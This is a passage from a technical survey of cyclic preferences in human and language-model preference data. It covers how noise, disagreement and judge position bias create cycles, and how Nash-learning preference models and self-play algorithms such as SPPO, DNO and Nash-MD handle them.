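Anyone with a copy of KataGo can replay its games against the adversary thousands of times, so the cycle between KataGo, the adversary and amateurs is almost certainly real. Preference data can rarely be checked this way. Typically, one person has compared two answers once, and nobody knows whether that person would make the same choice tomorrow or whether other people would agree. A cycle in such data may therefore reflect either what people want or mistakes.

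More or better labels remove some kinds of cycles but not others:

| Source of the cycle | Example | Effect of more labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling noise | A labeler clicks on the wrong answer | The cycle disappears |
| One person's changing preferences | A labeler wants detail in one session and brevity in the next | The cycle usually disappears, but can remain if the person switches between three or more rankings |
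| A majority of people who disagree | Three people rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB | The cycle remains, although each person is consistent |
| Changing criteria | Accuracy decides one comparison and brevity another | The cycle remains until labelers use the same criterion throughout |
| A biased language-model judge | The judge favors whichever answer it reads first | Repeating the same prompt does not help, but swapping the order may |

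### Cycles from noise alone

Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and a labeler gets each comparison right with probability p, independently of the others. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles:

- A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The labeler makes one mistake, so the probability is p²(1 − p).
- B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. The labeler makes two mistakes, so the probability is p(1 − p)².

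Adding these gives p(1 − p). A labeler who guesses (p = 0.5) produces a cycle 25% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time still produces a cycle 9% of the time.

Agreement between labelers gives an estimate of p, which can't be observed directly. Two such labelers disagree about a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the cycle rate. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, noise alone would produce cycles in about 15% of triples. The true figure is usually lower because the best and worst answers in a triple are easier to tell apart than adjacent ones. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and A beats B and B beats C each 80% of the time, noise produces cycles in 7.5% of triples, compared with 16% if every comparison were equally hard.

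Noise alone cannot push the rate above 25% if the best and worst answers are at least as easy to tell apart as the harder of the other two pairs. With one label per pair, the labels form a cycle 40% of the time in the cycle with uneven odds. But when each answer in a real cycle beats the next only 55% of the time, they form one 26% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Larger sets of answers make false cycles more common. With a fixed order of quality and 90% accuracy on every pair, the probabilities are:

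| Answers | At least one cycle | No answer beats all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 45% | 26% |
| 10 | 98% | 56% |

A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats all the others. The two columns differ because there can be a Condorcet winner even when weaker answers form a cycle. A report that most prompts have a cycle means little unless it also gives the number of answers and the error rate.

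### What a test needs

A test for real cycles needs a label for every pair in a set of at least three answers, since a dataset with two answers per prompt cannot contain a cycle. Each pair needs repeated, independent labels, with the answers shown in both orders. The test also needs a transitive null model, which predicts what the data would look like if there were no real cycles.

One null model is weak stochastic transitivity. If labelers choose X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, they must also choose X over Z at least half the time. Data that clearly violate this rule contain a majority cycle, which no reward model can represent.

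The other is the mixture model, which assumes that every choice comes from some consistent ranking, although the ranking can differ between people or change over time. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* tested it with the triangle inequality:

P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1

for every three options X, Y and Z. With up to five options, choices fit the mixture model exactly when they satisfy all these inequalities. In that study, people chose between all ten pairs of five items 15 times each, or 150 choices per person for one category of items.

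The two null models can lead to different conclusions about the same data. Three equal groups that rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB produce a majority cycle, because two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. But the left side of the inequality is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so the data fit the mixture model, as data from a mixture of rankings should.

The cycle with uneven odds fails both tests. If 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, at least 60% must hold both preferences. If their rankings are consistent, those people also prefer A to C, but in the example only 40% do. The cycle can therefore arise only if some people are inconsistent or change their criteria between comparisons.

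Satisfying the triangle inequality is weak evidence of consistency. With three options, two thirds of all possible combinations of choice rates satisfy it, including the 50% rates produced by pure guessing. The test becomes stricter with more options.

The number of labels needed depends on how large the majorities are. At the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 200 labels per pair to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% majority from an even split, and about 20 for an 80% majority. Five answers form ten pairs, so a search for 60% majorities takes about 2,000 labels per prompt. Another method needs only two independent labels per pair, collected on many prompts. It multiplies the cyclic parts of the two sets of labels, as with match results. This estimates the average size of the cyclic part but does not show which prompts have a majority cycle.

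### Evidence from people

In the best-known experiment, published in 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky had people choose repeatedly between gambles. From one gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose slightly and the prize shrank. Some participants chose the gamble with the larger prize when the chances of winning were close, but the one with the better chance when they were far apart, which creates a cycle. Tversky had used a pretest to select participants who seemed likely to behave this way, so the experiment shows that such cycles can occur but not how common they are.

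In 2011 Michel Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the results were consistent with the mixture model. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, a 2025 review, cites this work for its conclusion that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce.

The choice of null model also matters for studies of individuals. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) comment on a study that looked for brain activity linked to cyclic preferences. The original researchers had identified people with such preferences using their own index, which Brown and colleagues criticize because it is not based on a model of choice. They reclassified the participants using both null models.

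Choices between gambles may be a poor guide to comparisons of long written answers, which differ in many more ways. More direct evidence comes from Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who studied how consistently people rate material used to train and test language models. They used two datasets:

- PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot responses. The same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of nearly identical items.
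- PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The difference was at least 15 points in 240 of 673 pairs of similar prompts.

One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The PluriHarms figure overstates inconsistency, because more than half of the 673 observations came from pairs of prompts in which one was more harmful than the other. In about 29% of the 281 observations of equivalent prompts, the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

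These results measure how unstable people's judgments are. They cannot reveal cycles, because a person who gives each answer one score has put the answers in order. If judgments are equally unstable when people compare answers, noise will create many false cycles, but the study does not estimate how many real ones there are. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that more widely used datasets lack the repeated items needed to measure even this instability.

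A larger dataset does not solve the problem. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines three sources into a dataset of 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, but checks transitivity only for language-model judges. One of the sources, SHP-2, infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. It counts a comment as preferred to an earlier one if the later comment has a higher score. Each comment has a single score, so these preferences can never form a cycle, even if the voters' own preferences do.

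Apparently, no large study has directly measured how often human comparisons of language-model answers form real cycles. The success of ordinary reward models is indirect evidence that cycles may not matter much. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models using only the Bradley–Terry formula, and their best model outperformed all other open reward models on seven benchmarks. But they selected much of the training data partly by whether earlier reward models agreed with the labels, which could have removed comparisons that belong to cycles. Benchmarks that check individual choices also cannot show whether the remaining errors come from noise, disagreement or cycles.

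### Whether more answers make cycles certain

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argue on theoretical grounds that cycles are almost unavoidable. They prove that the probability of a majority cycle among n answers is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The theorem makes these assumptions:

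- There are at least three labelers, and each has a strict ranking of all the answers.
- The labelers draw their rankings independently from the same Luce model. In this model, every answer has a weight. A labeler picks the top answer with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the next from those left, and so on.
- All weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, so no answer can be better than the rest by an unlimited factor.

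The constants depend on the number of labelers and on the bounds for the weights.

A simple case shows why cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. Suppose three labelers rank the answers and all weights are equal. For any three answers, the labelers can combine their rankings in 6³ = 216 ways, of which 12 produce a majority cycle. If all combinations are equally likely, each triple has a 5.6% chance of forming a cycle. Now divide 150 answers into 50 separate triples. The chance that none of them forms a cycle is (204/216)⁵⁰, or about 6%. Including the other triples that the 150 answers form would make the chance of having no cycles even lower.

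However, this does not show that the wider population has cyclic preferences. Under the Luce model, a person shown two answers with weights λ₁ and λ₂ prefers the first with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithms of the weights as scores. If the weights differ, the population behind the theorem has no majority cycles, and a reward model can represent its preferences exactly. The cycles arise because a small panel is an unreliable sample of that population. For a fixed set of answers with different weights, cycles become rarer as the panel grows.

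If the panel is the entire group whose preferences count, as in a committee, its majority cycles are real. But for a company that hires a few labelers to represent millions of users, the theorem is mainly a reason to be wary of small panels.

A cycle also need not affect which answer is best. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers, the first three of which form a cycle. The first beats the second 51% of the time, the second beats the third 51% of the time, and the third beats the first 54% of the time. The fourth beats the others 53%, 52% and 51% of the time. No reward model can represent all these majorities, but the fourth answer is a Condorcet winner, and always giving it is the only Nash equilibrium.

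The same paper also proves that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers, n, grows. With three labelers, the probability of one falls at a rate of about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, much more slowly than cycles appear. The result uses the same model of a finite panel, in which the answer with the highest weight beats all the others in the underlying population.

### Language-model judges

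Developers increasingly use language models in place of human labelers. A model can compare every pair of answers at low cost, so there is much more evidence about cycles in model judgments than in human ones.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models judge answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. They selected sets of three language models and counted how often a judge's preferences among the three answers violated transitivity. Each judge saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results.

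| Judge | Violations | Accuracy at which noise alone would give this rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% | 91% to 96% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% | 65% to 70% |

The last column applies the formula p(1 − p), assuming all comparisons are equally hard. GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to the 25% that guessing would produce. With GPT-4-Turbo, violations were most common when all three models were about equally good, as expected if the judge has trouble telling similar answers apart. This makes noise a plausible explanation for much of the inconsistency, but it does not rule out real cycles.

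However, a judge's errors can be systematic. Suppose a judge always prefers the first answer it reads, and sees A before B, B before C and C before A. Its preferences then form a cycle regardless of what the answers contain. Xu and colleagues found that this position bias contributed to the violations but was not the only cause.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all instructions, the violations did not produce any cycles among 20 language models. Cycles did appear, though rarely, when the judge saw each pair only once in a random order. Training a language model involves choosing between answers to individual prompts, so the lack of cycles in a ranking of models is weak evidence about whether they will occur in training.

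*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studied models' own preferences between questions from Quora, found fewer cycles in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models. Without the models that had a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. Some of the apparent improvement in consistency may therefore come from less position bias.

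Two other explanations do not require a judge to make mistakes. *ELSPR* (2025) attributes cycles partly to answers too similar for the judge to distinguish and partly to answers that are better in different ways. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that a model can switch between several consistent rankings when it answers the same question repeatedly. Combining its choices can then produce a cycle that none of the rankings contains, as the mixture model allows.

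### Splitting a judgment into criteria

If conflicting criteria cause cycles, judging one criterion at a time should reduce them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back to Blackwell* on 100 prompts, each with a checklist of what a good answer should do. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated several answers per prompt, and a larger one, Qwen3-14B, compared them. The larger model gave a single verdict based on the whole checklist in one version and judged each item separately in the other.

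Judging items separately reduced the share of cases with a cycle and the share without a Condorcet winner, but neither fell to zero. This suggests that combining criteria causes some of the cycles, though narrower questions may also be easier to answer correctly. With many answers, cycles were common whether items were judged separately or together. Zhang and colleagues reduced noise by averaging five judgments and both orders for each pair, but did not compare the results with a transitive null model. Even a small remaining error rate would produce more cycles as the number of answers grows.

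Consistent judgments on each criterion can also form a cycle when someone combines them. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found an example in a benchmark that compares language models by accuracy, response time and length of output. On questions about formal logic, three models scored as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
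| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, lower time and shorter length count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Picking the winner of each pair by most criteria won therefore produces a cycle, although each criterion alone ranks the three models in a consistent order.

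Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Because they searched many combinations of models and metrics, this shows that cycles are easy to find, but not that a typical triple forms one. They also identify conditions that rule cycles out. One is that the models can be placed along a line so that each metric's ranking peaks at one point and falls with distance from it in either direction. This condition held in all subjects for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, so whether several criteria produce cycles depends on how they conflict.

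### A dataset built to contain cycles

Some of the clearest cycles in preference data were created deliberately. To test a preference model that can represent cycles, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, constructed data from UltraFeedback, a large collection of answers rated separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three answers to the same prompt that formed a cycle when the criterion changed from one comparison to the next. In one example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness and C beats A on honesty.

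This cycle appears only because the researchers switched from honesty to helpfulness for one comparison and then removed the names of the criteria. No judge expressed the cycle, and on honesty alone the order is C, A, B.

Zhang and colleagues built four such datasets, with 216 to 363 instances each. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while Bradley–Terry reward models predicted between 50% and 63%. A Bradley–Terry model can score at most 67% on three-way cycles, because any fixed ranking of three answers in a cycle gets at most two of the three comparisons right. The reward models came close to this limit on three of the four datasets, although Zhang and colleagues compare their performance to random guessing. The test used different pairs from training, but they came from the same dataset. It shows that the new model can learn cycles when the data contain them, but provides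 no evidence of how often people's preferences form cycles.

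## Setting up preference learning as a game

A reward model must rank responses even when the preferences behind its data form a cycle. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) instead train a model of the preference function, which gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another for a given prompt. They then look for a language model whose responses no other model can beat on average. This method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), works whether or not the preferences contain cycles.

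### The preference game

Two players with policies π and π′ answer the same prompt. The first player's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response:

P(π over π′) = the average of P(y over y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′.

The second player gets one minus this amount. Subtracting one half from both payoffs gives a symmetric zero-sum game. The goal is to find a Nash equilibrium of this game, the policy with the highest worst-case payoff across opponents.

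A whole response counts as a single move, so the game ends after each player makes one move. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, so one model can play a mixed strategy without a stored population. But there are far too many possible responses to write down a payoff matrix.

A, B and C in the cycle with uneven odds can also stand for three responses to one prompt. If each pair is compared equally often, a language model that only maximizes Bradley–Terry scores always answers A, while the equilibrium mixes A, B and C in the ratio 3:1:3.

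| Policy | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Equilibrium mixture | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The mixture always breaks even on average, so it is the better choice only for someone who cares about the result against the worst-case opponent.

### How scores depend on the data

Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses in the data. In a cycle, these averages, and therefore which response ranks first, depend on how often each response appears in the data. The table shows the averages for the example, counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie.

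| Share of A, B and C in the data | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 57% | 50% | 43% | A |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 52% | 29% | 55% | C |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 45% | 71% | 48% | B |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 73% | 50% | 27% | A |
| 3/7, 1/7, 3/7 | 50% | 50% | 50% | All equal |

Developers often collect new comparisons of the current model's responses and refit the reward model. If the current model mostly answers A, the new reward model scores C highest. Once the language model has been trained to answer C, the next reward model scores B highest, and the one after that scores A highest again. The language model goes through the same cycle as in plain self-play, but it is trained through a reward model.

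A preference model takes both responses as input, so with enough data, the probability it learns for a pair doesn't depend on how often that pair appears. Developers can therefore keep the model and add new data instead of starting again. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data, the model is still less accurate for rare responses.

They also argue that the equilibrium better reflects disagreement between people. In their example, three groups each strongly prefer one response over another in a different pair and are indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups are equally large, the equilibrium uses each response a third of the time. If the first group shrinks by one percentage point, the equilibrium shares move by a point or less, while a reward maximizer always gives the first response. If the group grows by one point instead, the reward maximizer switches entirely to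 the second. In practice the jump would be less abrupt, because reward-based training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

Odds multiply under Bradley–Terry, so a score can fit a set of preferences exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this condition to show when no reward fits. In the example, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 1.39, 1.39 and 0.41, which add up to 3.18, so no score fits them exactly. A nonzero sum does not prove that a cycle exists, and neither does a large cyclic part.

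Even when Bradley–Terry fits perfectly, maximizing the score and maximizing the win rate can lead to different policies if the choice of policy is restricted. Munos and colleagues assign scores of 0, log 9 and log 2 to three responses, and require the policy to choose the first response twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two gives the highest average score, about 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always choosing the third. But people prefer the third response to that mixture 50.5% of the time. A penalty for moving away from a reference model can have the same effect, so an improvement from NLHF is not by itself evidence of cycles.

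### The penalty for leaving a reference model

Munos and colleagues add such a penalty to the game:

P(π over π′) − α KL(π, ρ) + α KL(π′, ρ),

where ρ is the reference model, usually the language model before preference training, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They give two reasons for it. The preference model is more accurate on responses like those in its training data, and the reference model may be known to be safe. The penalty also guarantees a single equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as the quantal response equilibrium from economics.

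Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, write the equilibrium π as an equation:

π(y) is proportional to ρ(y) × exp(P(y over π) / α).

Each response starts with its probability under the reference model and gains or loses according to its win rate against the equilibrium itself. Because π appears on both sides, the equation usually has to be solved numerically. Suppose the reference model answers B 60% of the time, and A and C 20% each. The solutions are:

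| α | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 59% | 17% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 29% | 19% | 57% |
| 0.01 | 46% | 14% | 40% | 50.4% |
| No penalty | 43% | 14% | 43% | 50% |

With α = 0.1, A's share is almost three times C's, even though the two have equal shares in both the reference model and the original equilibrium. The penalty therefore does more than blend the two. It keeps B at twice its original equilibrium share, which helps A, because A beats B, and hurts C, because C loses to B.

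A strong penalty also limits which responses the model can learn to give. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can change the relative odds of two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/α), or about 22,000 for α = 0.1. A response that the reference model almost never gives may stay rare even if everyone prefers it.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a broad class of penalties that includes KL. They prove a bound on exploitability in the penalized game that grows with the square of the preference model's error, so halving a small error cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound weakens as the penalty shrinks, and the proof assumes that a product of response features determines preferences, as in the General Preference Model below.

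### Models that read both responses

The most direct way to model preferences is with a language model that reads the prompt and both responses and outputs the probability that the first is better. It can represent any cycle, but it can have the same position bias as a language-model judge. According to Zhang and colleagues, who built the cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, shuffling the order of the responses during training reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. Averaging the results for both orders eliminates it but takes twice as much computation.

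Comparing many responses adds even more computation. Five responses form 10 pairs, which take 20 model calls to compare in both orders, while a reward model needs only five calls. Fifty responses take 2,450 calls, compared with 50 for a reward model. The difference matters for training methods that compare every sampled response with every other, but much less for the basic method of Munos and colleagues, which samples two responses per prompt and compares them once.

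### Comparing vectors

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues needs only one call per response. It turns each response into a vector, which it treats as a point in one or more planes. In each plane, the two responses play the disc game. With a single plane, the log-odds that a person prefers the response with vector v to the one with vector w are

λ(v₁w₂ − v₂w₁),

where λ is a positive weight that depends on the prompt. With more planes, the model adds up the results. Swapping the responses only flips the sign (the product is "skew-symmetric"), so their order cannot bias the comparison. Once the model has computed the vectors, comparing all pairs takes very little computation.

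A single plane can represent the 80/80/60 example. If A, B and C lie on a circle of radius 1 at 0, 98.4 and 196.8 degrees, and λ is 1.40, the formula gives 80% for A over B, 80% for B over C and 60% for C over A. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every vector has the form (r, 1), because the product of two such vectors is the difference between their scores r.

With enough planes, the model can represent any table of preferences. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses three planes and reports that they roughly separate helpfulness from verbosity, accuracy from fluency, and safety from directness.

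Zhang and colleagues also use the log-odds instead of the win probability as the payoff for training the language model. In the example, this moves the equilibrium only slightly, to 43.6% A, 12.8% B and 43.6% C. But if preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the payoff becomes a difference between scores, and the game reduces to ordinary reward maximization.

### Adding a score for overall quality

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* argues that the General Preference Model can fail when one response beats every member of a cycle. Suppose a fourth response, D, beats A, B and C. In a single plane, D beats only responses less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. A, B and C surround the center, so no half-turn contains all three, and no position lets D beat them all.

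A second plane solves the problem. A, B and C keep their positions in the first plane and share a single point in the second, where they tie. D sits at the center of the first plane, where it ties with all three. In the second plane, D sits a quarter turn clockwise from their shared point, where it beats them.

The paper also claims that for any fixed number of planes, some cycle rules out a response like D. Its proof places the members of a cycle at the same angles in every plane. D's total score against them then follows a sine wave around the circle, so it is negative against at least one member if the cycle has enough members. But the proof keeps those vectors fixed. A single plane with a larger weight would produce the same preferences within the cycle and leave the other planes free for D.

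The claim does hold for some harder cycles. Suppose that reproducing a cycle's exact log-odds requires every available plane, and that some mixture of all its members ties with each member in average log-odds. Then the members' vectors, weighted by that mixture, add up to zero. Any new response therefore has an average score of zero against the mixture, so it cannot beat every member.

The paper's solution, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds a separate score to the product:

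log-odds of y over y′ = r(y) − r(y′) + the product of their vectors.

The product has a limited size, so D beats every member of the cycle if its score is high enough. The score and the product correspond to the transitive and cyclic parts of a game, but the trained model does not separate the two cleanly. The product is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model with vectors of length 1, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), so the product also contained information about overall quality. Its size therefore does not measure how cyclic the preferences are.

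The score also adds less flexibility than the formula suggests. It amounts to an extra plane reserved for ranking, so a General Preference Model with one more plane could learn the same preferences. In a test on artificial data with a cycle and a dominant response, the hybrid model learned faster than a two-plane General Preference Model and reached higher accuracy. Both models first learned that the dominant response wins, which settled three of the six pairs and raised accuracy from 50% to 75%. They then learned the cycle.

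### Small gains in accuracy

On standard benchmarks, the more flexible models are only slightly more accurate. In RewardBench, a model picks the better of two responses, and in most of RewardBench 2 it picks the best of four. The table shows average accuracy in percent for two base models, Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Llama with 8 billion. For the General Preference and hybrid models, it shows the better result from two versions, one with a single plane for the vectors and one with two.

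| Benchmark | Base model | Source | Bradley–Terry | General Preference | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Gemma | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9 | 80.4 | – |
| RewardBench | Gemma | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench | Llama | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6 | 91.6 | – |
| RewardBench | Llama | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
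| RewardBench 2 | Llama | *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 7.4 points for Gemma with the best version of their General Preference Model, which has three planes. Most of this gain seems to come from a weak Bradley–Terry baseline. When all the models were retrained for the hybrid model paper, the General Preference Model did about as well as before, but Bradley–Terry improved by almost five points.

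The hybrid model leads the better of the other two by 0.9 to 1.2 points throughout the table. Design changes matter about as much. On RewardBench 2, dropping the requirement that vectors have length 1 raised the larger Llama version's average by 0.6 points, to above the best result in the table. The paper also emphasizes questions with several equally good answers, where the Llama-based hybrid model scored 74.5% and Bradley–Terry 73.5%. Judging by the percentages, that category has 102 questions, so the difference is one question.

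None of these gains shows that representing cycles helps. A reward model with the right scores could always pick the better of two responses, or the best of four, without representing a cycle. The gains may come from the extra numbers making the models easier to train.

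## Choosing a self-play preference optimization algorithm

A preference model defines the game, and an algorithm trains the language model to play it by turning comparisons into changes in the probabilities of responses. About a dozen such algorithms have appeared since 2023, and nearly all build on one update, in which the current policy plays against itself. They differ in the exact opponent, the loss function, and whether the final policy or only the average of all policies approaches an equilibrium.

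### One policy plays both sides

The preference game has two players, but training needs only one policy. Both players choose from the same responses, and one player's gain is the other's loss. If they start from the same policy and follow the same update rule, they have the same win rates and change in the same way, so they stay identical. Munos and colleagues note that it is therefore enough to follow one of them. In practice, one language model writes two responses to a prompt and a judge picks the better one.

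Let π_t be the current policy and r(y) = P(y over π_t) the win rate of response y against it. The next policy π maximizes

the average of r(y), with y drawn from π, − (1/η) KL(π, π_t),

where η is the step size. Without the second term, the next policy would always give the response with the highest win rate, which is plain self-play with exact best responses. With it, setting the derivative to zero for each response gives log(π(y)/π_t(y)) = η r(y) + a constant, or

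π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_t(y) × exp(η r(y)).

This is the multiplicative weights rule, which papers on language models often call mirror descent. The table shows one step with η = 1 on the 80/80/60 example, where A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% and C beats A 60%.

| Response | Start | Win rate against the start | After one step | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3% | 0.567 | 35.6% | 42.9% |
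| B | 33.3% | 0.500 | 33.3% | 14.3% |
| C | 33.3% | 0.433 | 31.1% | 42.9% |

The step moves towards A and away from C, although both have equal weight in the equilibrium. B's share hardly changes, although it must fall by more than half to reach the equilibrium. C's win rate rises above 50% only when A is more than three times as common as B. That takes ten steps, by which time A has 60% and C has 22%. C then recovers, and the policy spirals outward around the equilibrium, for the same reason that gradient learners do in other games.

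The new policy beats the old one 50.3% of the time. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that an exact update always beats the policy it started from. Beating the old policy is the same misleading signal here as in ordinary self-play.

### From the update to a loss function

A language model cannot apply the update directly, because making the probabilities add up to one would require a sum over all possible responses. Comparing two responses removes the unknown constant:

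log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_{t+1}(y′)) − log(π_t(y)/π_t(y′)) = η (r(y) − r(y′)).

The win rates on the right are also expensive to measure. Several algorithms avoid them by sampling two responses from π_t, asking which is better, and minimizing

(log(π(w)/π(l)) − log(π_t(w)/π_t(l)) − η/2)²,

where w is the winner and l the loser. Every win has the same target, η/2, however narrow the preference. This works because the targets average out. If one response wins 60% of its comparisons with another, the average target is 0.6 × η/2 − 0.4 × η/2 = 0.1η, which is η times its score in the game.

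The loss then fits differences between ratings to these scores, and the best-fitting rating of each response is its average score against the current policy. The same calculation extracts the transitive part of a payoff matrix. Each update therefore follows only the transitive part of the game, calculated by weighting each response by how often the current policy gives it. The cyclic part affects training only because the ratings change as the policy changes.

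The argument requires both responses to be random samples from π_t. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou et al., 2026) instead samples five responses per prompt and trains on the best and the worst, following earlier work. This makes better use of each prompt, but the averages are no longer exact.

An older method, identity preference optimization (IPO), introduced this type of loss, but it compares responses from a fixed policy and so learns a best response to that policy. If the fixed policy always answers A, IPO learns to answer C, which beats A but loses to B. Online IPO samples responses from the current policy instead.

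### Methods whose average converges

SPO, which Swamy and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the most direct version. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as training a single learner, using its responses' win rates against its own samples as the reward.

SPPO, from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), turns the update into a regression for each response:

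(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(r̂(y) − ½))²,

where r̂(y) is an estimate of the win rate. The ½ replaces the unknown constant. A policy wins exactly half its games against itself, so this is accurate for small steps. The main cost is estimating r̂. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, calculate that getting within 0.1 of the true win rate takes more than 100 yes-or-no comparisons per response. For 95% confidence, the same formula gives 185. A preference model that outputs probabilities needs fewer, so SPPO suits developers who have a fast one. A variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), adjusts the target according to how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning.

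Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) converts the difference between two win rates into a target probability, 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))), and trains the model to match it with a cross-entropy loss. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target is always between 27% and 73%. The version that people actually run differs in three ways:

- An annotator, usually a stronger language model, rates each response against a written guideline. The candidates include one response from a stronger "teacher" model.
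- Training uses only pairs whose ratings are far apart, plus some pairs from earlier iterations.
- The loss treats the target as 100%, which makes it the same as the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO).

Tsai and colleagues, who rebuilt this version independently, point out that the theoretical guarantee does not apply to it. It also cannot respond to cycles within a set of candidates, because the annotator gives each response a single rating. That rating is made against a fixed guideline, so unlike a win rate, it does not change with the policy.

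For SPO, SPPO and the theoretical version of DNO, only the average of all policies converges, but developers release the final policy. Even for the average, the guarantee is uninformative for short runs. Zhang and colleagues prove that after T exact updates, the average policy's duality gap, which is twice its exploitability, is at most 4√D/√T. D is the distance from the starting policy to the policy hardest to reach, and equals the negative logarithm of the starting policy's probability for its least likely response. The gap is never above 1, so the bound is informative only if T exceeds 16D. With three equally likely responses, that takes 18 updates. If the starting policy gives some response a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, as is ordinary for long text, it takes more than 1,600. Zhang and colleagues report that three iterations are typical in practice.

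### Methods that converge to a penalized equilibrium

A penalty for leaving a reference policy makes the final policy converge. Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, first mixes the current policy with the reference ρ:

mixture(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ηα) × ρ(y)^(ηα),

where α is the strength of the penalty. The algorithm then applies the basic update to this mixture, using win rates against the mixture itself. With suitably shrinking steps, the KL divergence between the penalized equilibrium and the final policy is at most 8/(α²(T + 1)). For α = 0.1, getting this bound down to 0.1 takes about 8,000 updates.

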